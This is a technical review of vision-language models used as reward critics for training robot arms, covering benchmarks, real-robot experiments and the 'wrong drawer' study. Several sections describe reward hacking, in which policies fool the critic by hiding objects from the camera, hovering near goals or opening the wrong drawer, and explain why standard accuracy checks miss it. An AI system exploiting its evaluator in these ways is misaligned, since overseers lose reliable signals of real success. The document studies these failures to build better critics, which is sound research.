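RoboReward 8B is Qwen3-VL 8B with extra training, which cut its error by a quarter. GPT-5 mini may have had an advantage, because artificial failures were included only if it had accepted their scores. On RoboArena, where people supplied the scores, GPT-5 mini came fifth but still beat the larger GPT-5, so the filtering can't fully explain how well it did.

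The last column matters to anyone choosing a critic for a particular robot. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 was off by more than two points on average on videos of a pair of robot arms handling a towel, but by only 0.3 on Austin VIOLA, a set of household tasks such as laying a table. RoboReward 8B, the best critic overall, had four times that error on Austin VIOLA. Camera position doesn't explain all of this variation. Two data sets from Berkeley were both filmed from the robot's point of view, but Gemini 3 Pro had an error of 0.395 on the first and 1.394 on the second, while GPT-5.2 had 1.407 on the first and 0.521 on the second. The data sets also differ in their robots and tasks, so we can't tell from the scores which difference caused each model's errors.

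The researchers also trained the 4B critic without artificial failures. Its overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, but its error on RoboArena fell slightly, from 0.806 to 0.797. They conclude that a critic needs artificial failures to work across many different robots. That is plausible, but outside RoboArena, every failure in the test was made the same way as the artificial failures used in training. A critic trained only on 5s for those robots would naturally keep answering 5. The result shows that training on artificial failures helps a critic recognize more of them. But in a relabelled video, the robot usually completes another task competently, which looks quite different from attempting the right task and failing.

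### Asking the critic to describe the video

To investigate Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5's mistakes, the researchers took three videos it had scored wrongly, including those of the toy monkey and the opened drawer, and gave it a separate prompt, "Describe the video in great detail."

| Task | What happened | Score | The model's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the drawer out | The gripper ended up to the right of the handle, and the drawer stayed closed | 5 | The fingers close around the handle and the arm pulls back, "dragging the wooden box with it" |
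| Pull the drawer out | The drawer opened | 2 | The gripper stops in front of the handle, "appearing ready to grasp it" |
| Move a toy monkey onto a towel | The gripper held the monkey above the towel | 5 | The gripper lowers the monkey, "placing the toy onto the cloth" |

The model identified the objects well, down to the label on a can of green beans in the background, but it made mistakes about the few moments that decided the outcome.

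The scores for the opened drawer and the monkey fit the descriptions. A gripper ready to grasp a handle has made minimal progress, which is a 2, and a toy resting on the towel is a 5. This suggests that the model misread the scenes but applied the scale sensibly. The closed drawer case is less clear. The description mentions a box with a handle but no drawer, and dragging a box across a table isn't the same as opening a drawer, so a 5 would have been too generous even if the description had been accurate.

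The model's description can't prove what went wrong in the scoring, because the model wrote it in answer to a different prompt and may have interpreted the video differently the second time. The researchers suspect that the model fills gaps in what it sees with a typical story about a robot handling an object. The prompt for the description probably didn't suggest that story, since it didn't mention the task. A more direct test would be to give the model an accurate written account of the attempt and ask for a score. If that score were correct, the problem would be in how the model reads the video. The scale also leaves some doubt about the correct score for the monkey video. If holding on to the toy counts as a minor flaw, the correct score might be 4, and the model was off by only one point.

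Some evidence from other models suggests that misreading is a large part of the problem. *Robo2Process* (2026) tested 11 open models on questions about what was happening in robot videos. The models that answered better also tended to have lower errors on RoboRewardBench, with a rank correlation of 0.818. But a generally stronger model would probably do better on both tests, whatever caused its scoring errors.

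### A robot arm learns from the scores

The researchers then trained a real WidowX robot arm on the monkey and drawer tasks. The arm started with a policy that had learned from demonstrations and seldom succeeded at either task. Training ran for 6,000 steps per task, with at most 70 steps per attempt, so each policy had at least 85 attempts to learn from. The reward at the end of each attempt was either a person's label (1 for success, 0 for failure) or a critic's score. These are the success rates over 20 trials.

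| Source of reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With 20 trials, small differences mean little. Gemini's 10% on the monkey task is two successes, compared with one before training. Even the gap between RoboReward's 10 successes and the person's 15 on that task could be due to chance. RoboReward's lead over Gemini is much harder to explain by chance.

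The misread videos suggest how Gemini's scores could have hurt the robot's performance. A robot that earns a 5 for holding the monkey over the towel, like the hand that hovered in front of the ball, gains nothing by finishing the task. The researchers don't report how often the trained robot ended an attempt this way, so this explanation is a guess.

RoboReward 8B had not seen either task, but it had trained on thousands of examples with the same type of arm. GPT-5 mini might have done even better, but the researchers didn't use it to train the robot. On the benchmark's videos of this arm, GPT-5 mini's error was 0.530, compared with 0.770 for RoboReward 8B and 1.000 for Gemini.

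### Does a lower error mean a better robot?

The two critics ranked in the same order on the benchmark and on the robot arm. The researchers had also tested in simulation whether more accurate critics produce better policies. They saved a VLM at several stages of its training as a critic, measured each version's error on videos it hadn't seen, and used its scores to train policies. Across three tasks, the correlation between a critic's accuracy and the resulting policy's success was 0.83.

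This is good evidence that a more accurate critic usually helps, but it doesn't show how well the benchmark predicts training with a new critic. All the simulated critics were versions of one VLM, so the later ones may have made the same kinds of mistakes less often. Critics from different companies can have the same average error but make very different mistakes, like the two critics with the eight videos. The test videos are also fixed, while a policy in training can shift towards behavior that its critic overrates. RoboReward 8B overrates some attempts too. In one example in *TrustRoboReward* (2026), it gave a 5 to an attempt that deserved a 1, and *CriticHack* found that training on its scores led a simulated robot to open the wrong drawer more often.

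### Accepting only a confident "yes"

Researchers can reduce a critic's false positives without retraining it by requiring a higher probability for a positive judgment. *VLAW* sets a threshold of 0.8 on the probability that the VLM assigns to "yes" as the next word of its answer. *TOPReward* (2026) uses the probability of a positive answer as the reward, which preserves the model's uncertainty instead of reducing it to yes or no.

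The *VLAW* researchers introduced the threshold because plain answers were too optimistic. Here are those answers for the 40 hand-labelled attempts.

| | Critic answers yes | Critic answers no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 15 | 7 | 22 |
| Failure | 8 | 10 | 18 |

More than a third of the attempts the critic accepted were failures. The threshold screens out many of these, but it can't recover the 7 of 22 successes that the critic had already rejected, because an answer that wasn't "yes" to begin with won't pass a stricter test. With the threshold, the critic can be expected to miss at least those seven, or about a third of the successes, and probably more.

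*VLAW* can tolerate this because of how its robot learns. In each round, a video model generates 500 new attempts per task, and the robot imitates only those the critic accepts, along with real successes labelled by people. Rejecting a good generated attempt mostly wastes some computing time, but accepting a bad one trains the robot to imitate a failure. A robot that learns directly from rewards can tolerate fewer missed successes. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) notes that such a robot needs a critic that gives few false positives but still recognizes enough successes to provide a useful signal.

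After two rounds, average success on five real tasks, such as scooping snacks and wiping a whiteboard, had risen from 46% to 87%. Imitating only the real successes raised it to 75%. The researchers didn't train a comparison policy without the threshold, so the threshold's share of the gain is unknown.

The imagined videos can also contain errors that no critic could detect. The researchers replayed the robot's recorded actions in the video model and compared the imagined outcomes with the real ones. A video model trained only on expert demonstrations showed the robot succeeding in 11 of 20 cases where it had really failed. Even a critic that read those videos perfectly would have approved actions that fail on the real robot. After training on the robot's own attempts, including its failures, the video model made this mistake in only 1 of 20 cases.

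A threshold also removes only the mistakes that the critic makes with low confidence. If the critic judges with full confidence that a monkey hovering above the towel is on it, the video passes whether the threshold is 0.5 or 0.8.

### Newer critics

Google has since released two successors to Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. Graesser and Xu (2026) report in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* that the first is better at detecting success and at combining several camera views, which could help it judge whether a toy is touching a towel. Hansen and Xu (2026) write in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the second detects success from raw video instead of still images, so it can catch slips and spills along the way. It identified when an event happened with 91.3% accuracy and sorted video frames into five levels of progress with 57.4% accuracy, compared with 20% for random guessing on the sorting task.

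In October 2026, *FLORA* (Leng, Man and colleagues) tested more recent general models on RoboRewardBench, along with Flora-Rewarder, a critic the team had trained at NVIDIA.

| Critic | Error |
|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.400 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.554 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.682 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.780 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.833 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.882 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.996 |

Special training still makes a large difference. Qwen3.5-27B, the model on which Flora-Rewarder is based, had an error of 0.848 without this training. Scores from different papers are harder to compare, because they depend on how the testers present the videos and extract the answers. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) measured an error of 1.11 for RoboReward 8B, far above the 0.665 that its developers reported. *Robometer* (2026), which presents a rival critic, argues that the benchmark suits large general models because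 it has only five labels and scores only the end of an attempt.

Some of the remaining errors seem to come from how critics use the scoring scale, not from misreading the video, since a critic can rank two attempts correctly and still give them different scores than people would. Flora-Rewarder's advantage over GPT-6 Astra comes from partly completed tasks. In one, a robot had to knock a bottle off a table but only tipped it over. The correct score was 3, and Astra gave it a 1. But on a separate set of 567 attempts, Astra was better than Flora-Rewarder at ranking them from worst to best.

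Leng and colleagues also had the critics label robot videos moment by moment as normal, suboptimal or failed. When a component fell in one video, both Astra and Flora-Rewarder mentioned it, but only Flora-Rewarder called it a failure. Astra judged the fall less severely than people did, whereas Gemini had described events that never happened. Across 40 videos, Astra was nearly as good as Flora-Rewarder at spotting bad actions, whether suboptimal or failed, but it labelled none of the 300 failed moments as failures.

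Flora-Rewarder found 53% of the failed moments, while no general model found more than 12%. But Flora-Rewarder also labelled about 11% of the 3,942 normal moments as failures. That is roughly 430 false alarms and 160 correct ones, so a robot that stopped at every alarm would usually stop when nothing had failed.

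## Robots trained from scratch on a model's judgement alone

The robot arm that learned from RoboReward's scores started with a policy trained on demonstrations, which occasionally did the task. The robots in *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) instead began with random movements and never received a demonstration, a success label or a true reward. Their only reward was a VLM's estimate, based on video, of how far the task had progressed.

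### How a progress estimate becomes a reward

SOLE-R1 is also the name of the critic they trained for this purpose, an 8-billion-parameter VLM based on Qwen3-VL. At each step, it receives the goal in words, the first frame of the video, the most recent frames and its own previous estimate. It writes down what has changed since the last step, whether the change helped and what remains to be done. Then it gives a progress value $p_t$ between −100 and 100. The reward is

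$$r_t = \psi \cdot \text{clip}(p_t, -c, c) ,$$

where clipping keeps the estimate between $-c$ and $c$, and the constant $\psi$ sets the scale.

The robot's reward at every step is therefore its current level of progress, however long ago it reached that level. Schroeder and colleagues also tried potential-based shaping, which rewards only changes in progress, but found that rewarding the level itself was sufficient.

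Rewarding the level of the critic's score at each step favours overrated states that the robot can reach quickly. Suppose an attempt lasts 20 steps, and the critic gives 100% both to a lifted cube and to a gripper that merely hides the cube from the camera. Everything else scores zero. A robot that lifts the cube at step 12 receives the full reward for 9 steps. A robot that hides it from step 5 receives the full reward for 16 steps, so hiding the cube yields more total reward even though the critic scores both states equally.

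An arm that moves at random gets into positions that nobody would record as a demonstration. It may knock the cube over, lean on the cabinet or block the camera. The critic has to score all of these scenes, and the learning algorithm makes the actions that led to a high score more common. Even an occasional true reward could teach the robot that hiding the cube achieves nothing. When the critic's scores are the only reward, the robot can instead learn to produce any scene within its reach that the critic wrongly scores highly.

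The critic's earlier mistakes can add to the problem, because it reads its last estimate and a false 100% at one step becomes evidence at the next. Schroeder and colleagues left the previous estimate out of some training examples so that SOLE-R1 would rely on the video. When they used Gemini as a critic, they warned it in the prompt that the previous value might be wrong and asked for a conservative estimate when in doubt.

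### Results on 40 tasks

Six of the tasks used a real Franka arm, and the other 34 ran in four simulators. The tasks included picking up a can, opening a microwave and pressing a button.

| Critic | Tasks with at least 50% success |
|---|---|
| SOLE-R1 | 24 |
| GPT-5 | 7 |
| Gemini (the better of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5) | 5 |

Critics that score robot videos without written reasoning, including RoboReward and Robometer, did even worse. Schroeder and colleagues report that robots trained with them almost never succeeded outside one simulator, Meta-World. RoboReward 8B had worked well for an arm that had already learned from demonstrations, so the starting policy seems to matter a great deal.

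The researchers built the winning model, SOLE-R1, themselves. It saw the view from the robot's wrist as well as an external view, while GPT-5 and Gemini saw only the external view, in the current and previous frames. That choice was fair, since it gave GPT-5 and Gemini their best results in a trial on ten simple tasks. When shown both views in one picture, they sometimes reported that there were several robots. On the real arm, they judged only half of the frames, because they needed eight or nine seconds per frame, compared with one second for SOLE-R1. SOLE-R1's training data also included examples from LIBERO, another of the four simulators.

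Whichever critic was used, a task counted as done if the robot met the success condition at any moment, so lifting a can and then dropping it was a success. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025, and newer general models such as GPT-6 Astra grade robot videos more accurately, so the gap may have narrowed.

### Perceived against true success

A low success rate doesn't show why a robot failed to learn. To find out, Schroeder and colleagues plotted each task by its perceived success and its true success. Perceived success, on the horizontal axis, is the highest progress estimate in each attempt, averaged over attempts. True success, on the vertical axis, is the highest true reward in each attempt, averaged in the same way.

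| | Low true success | High true success |
|---|---|---|
| High perceived success | Reward hacking | The robot learned the task, and the critic recognized it |
| Low perceived success | The signal was too weak to learn from | The robot learned the task, but the critic underrated it |

GPT-5 and the Gemini models failed mostly through reward hacking, even though Gemini's prompt asked for conservative estimates. SOLE-R1's failures more often came from a weak signal. Its robots hovered near an object, tapped a handle repeatedly, or kept regrasping something without moving it, and the estimates stayed low throughout. In many of these cases, the estimates also correlated poorly with true progress. They correctly indicated that the robot hadn't succeeded, but gave it little guidance on how to improve.

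The two failures need opposite fixes. A stricter critic would reduce hacking, but it would also give even less reward to a robot that already gets too little.

The plot uses the highest estimate in each attempt, so one misread frame can give an attempt a perceived success of 100%. A point in the hacking corner may therefore represent a robot that misleadingly appears successful throughout the attempt, or one that triggers a single bad estimate. The average estimate would help to tell them apart.

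Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with a different critic. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, they trained a simulated arm on an assembly task, using a VLM's yes/no verdicts as the reward. The reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task in any of five runs.

### What the critics misread

Schroeder and colleagues reviewed 100 attempts by hand and assigned each failure to one main error.

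| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Couldn't determine an object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Took a near-goal appearance for progress | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Reported a success that the images contradict | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

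Missed contacts lead to false negatives. A button press is brief and may fall between two frames the critic sees. The gripper can block the wrist camera just as it touches something, and a switch may look almost the same on and off. If the robot presses the button and the critic's estimate doesn't change, the learning algorithm has nothing to reinforce.

Ambiguous views are common in clutter, where only one camera may show whether the fingers hold an object or whether a part is fully inserted. SOLE-R1 tends to give a low estimate when the view is ambiguous. This makes it harder to exploit, but it also means the robot gets no reward for near misses, and it may need that reward to reach its first success.

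SOLE-R1 usually gave moderate scores to scenes that looked close to the goal, such as a gripper beside a handle or an object lined up with an opening. The general models were more likely to give them 100%. GPT-5 wrote that the robot had "fully opened the cabinet drawer", and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 wrote that a container was "being lifted into the air". In both cases, perceived success was high but true success was low.

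Policies can exploit the critic by hiding the object. When the gripper moves between the external camera and an object on the table, the image shows the gripper where the object used to be, and the critic may conclude that the arm has lifted it. A policy that learns to park the gripper there gets full marks without closing its fingers, much as the 2017 hand did with human judges. Schroeder and colleagues write that policies learned to place "the camera or objects" in such configurations. With GPT-5 and Gemini as critics, policies must have mostly positioned the gripper and the objects, since those critics never received the wrist camera's images.

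The percentages are shares of each critic's failures, so they don't show how often each critic failed. GPT-5 fell short of 50% success on 33 tasks and SOLE-R1 on 16. If the shares held across those tasks, missed contacts would explain about five tasks for either critic. False reports of success would explain about 14 tasks for GPT-5 and one or two for SOLE-R1. By this rough estimate, SOLE-R1 is no worse than GPT-5 at noticing contacts, and its advantage comes mainly from reporting fewer successes that never happened. (The 100 attempts cover all the critics together, so each column rests on a small sample.)

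### Training a critic on failed behaviour

RoboReward created examples of failure by changing the instruction or cutting a video short, whereas Schroeder and colleagues made a simulated robot fail. They inserted random movements into an expert demonstration, then either ended the attempt or steered the robot back to the demonstrated path. The robot might never reach the object, drop it halfway or miss the target. For pick-and-place tasks, they divided the data evenly among seven such stages.

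The simulator supplied the correct progress values. Let $d^{\text{grip}}_t$ be the distance from the gripper to the object and $d^{\text{goal}}_t$ the distance from the object to its goal. A weighted sum gives the remaining distance, which they then rescaled to a progress value between 0 and 1:

$$y_t = (1 - \beta)\, d^{\text{grip}}_t + \beta\, d^{\text{goal}}_t , \qquad v_t = \frac{y_{\max} - y_t}{y_{\max} - y_{\min}} .$$

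Suppose both distances start at 40 cm and $\beta$ is 0.5. When the gripper arrives at the object, $y$ has fallen from 40 to 20, so the robot is at 50% before it has moved anything. Some of the credit for near-goal appearances is therefore in the labels, and a critic that gives a hovering gripper a moderate score may be doing what its training taught it. (Read literally, the formula rescales each attempt by its own best and worst moments. That would give a failed attempt full marks at its closest point, so the researchers presumably took the scale from the original demonstration.)

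Real videos don't come with such distances, so Schroeder and colleagues used time instead. In a demonstration of 11 frames, the labels run from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. If the video plays up to frame 8 and then runs backwards through frames 7, 6 and 5, the labels rise to 70% and then fall to 60%, 50% and 40%. A critic trained on such videos can't rely on progress always rising with time.

The training data also included 1.2 million written explanations, from about 41,000 videos, of what had changed in each frame. Schroeder and colleagues added general questions about space, such as which object is in front of another, and pairs of pictures in which the critic had to spot the differences. A final stage of reinforcement learning rewarded the critic for accurate progress values, because ordinary training gives little weight to such a small part of each written answer.

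They then trained versions of the critic with one part of this data missing, and trained robots on each version.

| Missing from the critic's training | Effect on the robots' learning |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning about changes | Flatter and noisier rewards, and more failures from a weak signal |
| Failures made with random movements | Substantially more reward hacking |
| General data on space and changes between images | Less success, more reward hacking and more sensitivity to the camera's position |

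The second result is the most informative, because that critic still learned from reversed videos. Every frame of a reversed video comes from a successful attempt. If a critic has seen a gripper beside a handle only in videos where the drawer opened, it has little reason to learn that a gripper can be there without the drawer opening. The robots trained on this critic ended up in such scenes. They hovered near objects, lined things up or hid the failure from view, though the hacking was typically less extreme than with GPT-5 and Gemini.

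RoboReward's artificial failures mostly show competent movement, and they did little to improve its accuracy on natural failures. A policy that starts from random movements fails clumsily, and a critic probably has to be trained on clumsy failures to recognize them. More varied training data also helped. Robots learned more of the unseen tasks as Schroeder and colleagues increased the number of task types in the progress data from one to seven.

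### Rewriting the instruction

Gumbsch and colleagues tried a cheaper repair that leaves the critic's weights alone. A second VLM looks at a few demonstrations and at the critic's mistakes on them, then rewrites the task instruction. The new wording replaces the old one if it improves

$$\text{TNR} + 0.01 \cdot \text{TPR} ,$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the critic rejects and TPR is the share of successes that it accepts. The weights put nearly all the emphasis on avoiding false positives. In fact, an instruction that makes the critic reject everything already scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, so Gumbsch and colleagues ran the search ten times from different starting points to avoid getting stuck there.

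On a task with a can, the critic accepted 26.1% of the unfinished clips when given the original instruction. With the new instruction it accepted none, but it also recognized only 68.8% of the successes, down from 100%. Robots still learned better from the stricter critic. A real arm that had to put a lid on a pot had a 20% higher success rate after about 100 attempts. These robots also had demonstrations to learn from, so they could probably learn well even when the critic missed some successes.

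Some of the new instructions were odd, including one that described a blue stick as red, apparently because the VLM identified it as red when the gripper was next to it. The search also never tested an instruction on the kind of failure that a policy might discover later, because all the unfinished clips came from successful demonstrations.

### Weaknesses that remain

Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that SOLE-R1's rewards can be flat, noisy or badly scaled when the evidence is brief, hidden or ambiguous, and that policies can still exploit the model in unfamiliar situations. In one cluttered scene with an ambiguous instruction, its rewards raised an already trained policy's success rate only from 2% to a median of 12%. For real robots, they recommend limits on movement, emergency stops, human oversight and monitoring for reward hacking. Such monitoring needs at least some true labels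 of success or failure, because the critic's estimates are just as high when a robot has fooled it as when the robot has succeeded.

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ARS*, tested SOLE-R1 on a mistake that robots probably had few chances to exploit in the 40 tasks. In simulation, an arm moved one of two objects on a tabletop. SOLE-R1 judged the same video twice, once with the correct instruction and once with an instruction that named the other object, which the gripper never approached. The table shows for how much of the video the progress estimate was rising.

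| Critic | Correct instruction | Instruction naming the other object |
|---|---|---|
| SOLE-R1 | 73% | 64% |
| Robometer | 98% | 76% |
| ARS | 91% | 8% |

SOLE-R1's estimate rose nearly as often when the robot was handling the wrong object. Ignoring rises of one percentage point or less barely changed its result. ARS is Hu and colleagues' own system, in which one general VLM agent lists the events in a video and another checks each against fresh close-ups before assigning any progress.

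Hu and colleagues also used the critics to select which parts of 4,096 recorded attempts a robot should imitate. The robot's success rate on a set of long tasks was 44.2% when it imitated everything, 44.8% with SOLE-R1's selection and 57.9% with ARS's. ARS can use later frames to work out what happened earlier, but it needs many model calls for each video. They therefore consider it best suited to sorting recordings and leave its use as a live reward to future work.

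## Opening the wrong drawer

In Hu and colleagues' test, Robometer often gave the robot credit for handling the wrong object, although its developers had trained it to avoid this mistake. They released it in March 2026, two months after RoboReward. In their own robot experiment, Robometer accepted no failures, while RoboReward accepted dozens. In October, *CriticHack* found that simulated robots trained on Robometer's scores opened the wrong drawer more often than before, and that the usual ways of checking a critic would have missed this problem.

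### Learning from comparisons

Successful demonstrations are easy to label because progress can run from 0% to 100%, but failed attempts are harder. If a robot lifts a cup, drops it and knocks it further away, no percentage is obviously right, though the robot clearly did worse than in the demonstration. *Robometer* therefore trains its critic on comparisons between videos as well as on progress labels. The critic starts from a VLM with 4 billion parameters and is trained on more than a million videos of robots and people. It estimates progress and the probability of success at each frame of a video, and when given two videos, it also picks the one that does the task better.

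The comparisons came from three sources:

- A better and a worse attempt at the same task.
- Videos of two different tasks, with the instruction for one of them. The matching video should win, and the correct progress for the other is zero from start to finish.
- A demonstration and a copy of it that runs partly backwards.

The pairs with different tasks should teach a critic to check the instruction. On new videos, Robometer picked the matching video in 97.6% of these pairs. When both videos showed attempts at the same task, it picked the better one 82.5% of the time.

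The researchers then had a real robot arm learn to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. The critic supplied the progress reward and ended each attempt when it judged that the robot had succeeded. Each training run took about 40 minutes.

| Critic | Success before | Success after | Successes accepted in training | Failures accepted in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 4B | 20% | 55% | 6 | 45 |
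| Robometer | 20% | 85% | 18 | 0 |

RoboReward often gave 5 out of 5 when the arm picked up something other than the bowl. *TrustRoboReward* describes a similar case, in which the robot was told to put an onion in a pot but moved an egg. RoboReward 4B gave that attempt a 4, and the 8B version gave it a 5.

False successes were especially valuable to the robot here because it lost points on every step until the critic reported success. The loss per step was one point minus the predicted progress, which ranged from 0 to 1. At a predicted progress of 0.5, a robot whose attempt ended after 100 steps instead of the full 240 would lose 70 fewer points.

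Robometer's clean record comes from one robot learning one task. A bowl also looks different from most other things on a table. Training videos of different tasks usually differ in the scene, the movement and perhaps the robot, so a critic can often match the right video to an instruction without working out which object the instruction means. But the drawers of a cabinet look alike and require the same movement, so a critic can distinguish them only by position.

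### Success and wrong drawers rise together

*CriticHack* uses a simulated cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open, and the robot's instruction is "open the middle drawer". An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends up at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. A program checks both conditions using data from the simulator, while the critic gets only eight images.

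The robot began with a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into a short series of movements by refining it in several steps. The policy had learned from demonstrations, without a critic's scores. It succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. In each training run, this policy then made 5,040 more attempts and received a reward at the end of each. In some runs, the reward was Robometer's estimate of the probability of success. In the control runs, it was a ground-truth measure of how far the middle drawer was open at the end, as a fraction of 54 mm. All runs used the same training algorithm.

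| Reward | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer with a cost per step, as in the bowl experiment | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Ground truth | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 1.6 points for the ground-truth reward are within the margin of error, so that reward raised only success. All five Robometer runs raised both outcomes. The researchers repeated the comparison with three more runs per reward and got the same pattern. Over all eight runs per reward, luck alone would produce a difference this large about 2 times in 10,000.

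Even some of the new successes were flawed. In the eight Robometer runs, success rose by 10.0 points, but 5.1 of those points came from attempts where the robot opened the middle drawer and also pulled the upper one further out. With the ground-truth reward, such attempts accounted for 3.7 of the 14.5 points gained.

In the version with a penalty for each step, an attempt gains from being accepted early. In related attempts at the drawer task, Robometer's success test accepted 89% of the wrong-drawer failures and 73% of the real successes. It also accepted the wrong drawer sooner, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for the right one. The upper drawer's head start may be one reason.

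The researchers also trained a second policy in a different layout, starting from one that already had some training on both critics' scores. Training on Robometer's scores raised this policy's success rate by 8.4 points and its wrong-drawer failure rate by 3.8 points. The researchers then compared the old and new policies from identical starting positions. Of the attempts in which the old policy had opened neither drawer far enough to count, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures, and 50 wrong-drawer failures became successes. Training on Robometer's scores had made the robot more likely to open a drawer, whether it was the right one or the wrong one.

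The policies behaved similarly on a real Franka arm with a matching cabinet. They had no further training, and each row covers 120 trials.

| Policy | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on any reward | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the ground truth | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 14.2-point gap in the last column is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points. But each of the three policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer more often than any of the three trained on the ground truth.

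### Why the usual checks pass

Somebody who wants to train a robot with a critic would normally check that the critic separates successes from failures, and then that the robot's success rate rises. The success rate did rise, and Robometer also passes the first check, for which researchers commonly use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that the critic gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. A perfect critic gets 1, and a critic that scores at random gets 0.5.

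On the initial policy's 512 attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850. When the comparison included only successes and wrong-drawer failures, the AUROC fell to 0.539, barely better than chance.

Both figures can be true because most failures are easy to recognize. Let $S$ be the successes, $W$ the wrong-drawer failures, $N$ the other failures and $F$ all failures together. A randomly chosen failure belongs to $W$ with probability $\lambda = |W| / (|W| + |N|)$, so

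$$A_{S,F} = \lambda\, A_{S,W} + (1 - \lambda)\, A_{S,N} .$$

There were 72 wrong-drawer failures and 352 others, which makes $\lambda$ about 0.17. Robometer ranked successes above the other failures 91.4% of the time. The overall figure is therefore

$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 = 0.850 .$$

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, its overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. Something close to this happened in the second layout. Over 20,992 attempts by the initial policy and the policies trained from it, the overall AUROC was 0.813. But the AUROC between successes and wrong-drawer failures was only 0.372, which means the failures usually scored higher than the successes. Of the 16 highest-scoring attempts, 13 had opened the wrong drawer.

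To find out what Robometer had misunderstood, the researchers kept the images and changed the instruction. These are its average scores.

| Instruction | Robot opened the middle drawer | Robot opened the upper drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Robometer detected that the task involved a drawer, since its scores collapsed when the instruction mentioned a cup, but it didn't account for which drawer. When the instruction named the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle one still scored higher. RoboReward 8B made the same mistake, with average scores of 4.91 for the middle drawer and 4.83 for the top one. Changing the target drawer hardly changed the scores, whereas Jeung and colleagues had found critics whose scores changed when the wording changed but the goal didn't.

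The result limits what one can conclude from a critic's accuracy on recorded videos. *RoboReward* calls such accuracy an effective signal of how well a robot will learn, based on a correlation of 0.83 between the two. The Robometer researchers also found that versions of their critic with better rankings taught simulated robots faster on two tasks. The drawer experiment fits both findings, because Robometer was accurate overall and the robot did learn. But the evidence for *RoboReward*'s claim concerns success rates, which don't show how the robot fails the rest of the time. A robot that opens the wrong drawer of a medicine cabinet might hand somebody the wrong pills, whereas one that never reaches a drawer does little harm.

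### When an outcome becomes more common

On average, Robometer scored opening the wrong drawer slightly lower than opening the right one, 0.61 against 0.64. These averages don't explain why training made wrong-drawer failures more common.

Think of training as a search for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward, minus a penalty for departing from the initial policy $\pi_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(\tau)] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}\right] .$$

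Here $\tau$ is a complete attempt and $r(\tau)$ its reward. The second expectation is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two policies behave identically and positive otherwise. A large $\beta$ keeps the new policy close to the old one. Now define

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{r(\tau)/\beta}\right] .$$

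With this definition, the quantity to maximize becomes

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta) .$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its best value, zero, when $\pi = \pi_\beta$. The optimal policy is therefore the initial one tilted towards high rewards, with each attempt's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the results rescaled to sum to 1.

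To see what happens to a class of outcomes $c$, such as wrong-drawer failures, add up the probabilities of its attempts:

$$p_\beta(c) = p_0(c)\, \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta} \mid c]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}]} .$$

If $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the formula simplifies to

$$p_\beta(c) \approx p_0(c) \left(1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right) ,$$

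where $\bar r_c$ is the average reward of the class and $\bar r$ is the average over all attempts. An outcome grows when its average reward is above the overall average. It doesn't have to score higher than success.

On the drawer task, the overall average score was 0.32 because most attempts achieved little. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both scored far above that, so both became more common and other failures became less common. The next table applies the tilt with $1/\beta = 2$, which roughly reproduces the measured fall in other failures. The score of 0.18 for those failures follows from the published averages.

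| Outcome | Average score | Share before | Multiplied by $e^{2r}$ | Share after the tilt | Share measured after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.64 | 17.2% | 3.60 | 29.7% | 27.4% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.61 | 14.1% | 3.39 | 22.9% | 25.0% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 68.8% | 1.43 | 47.4% | 47.6% |

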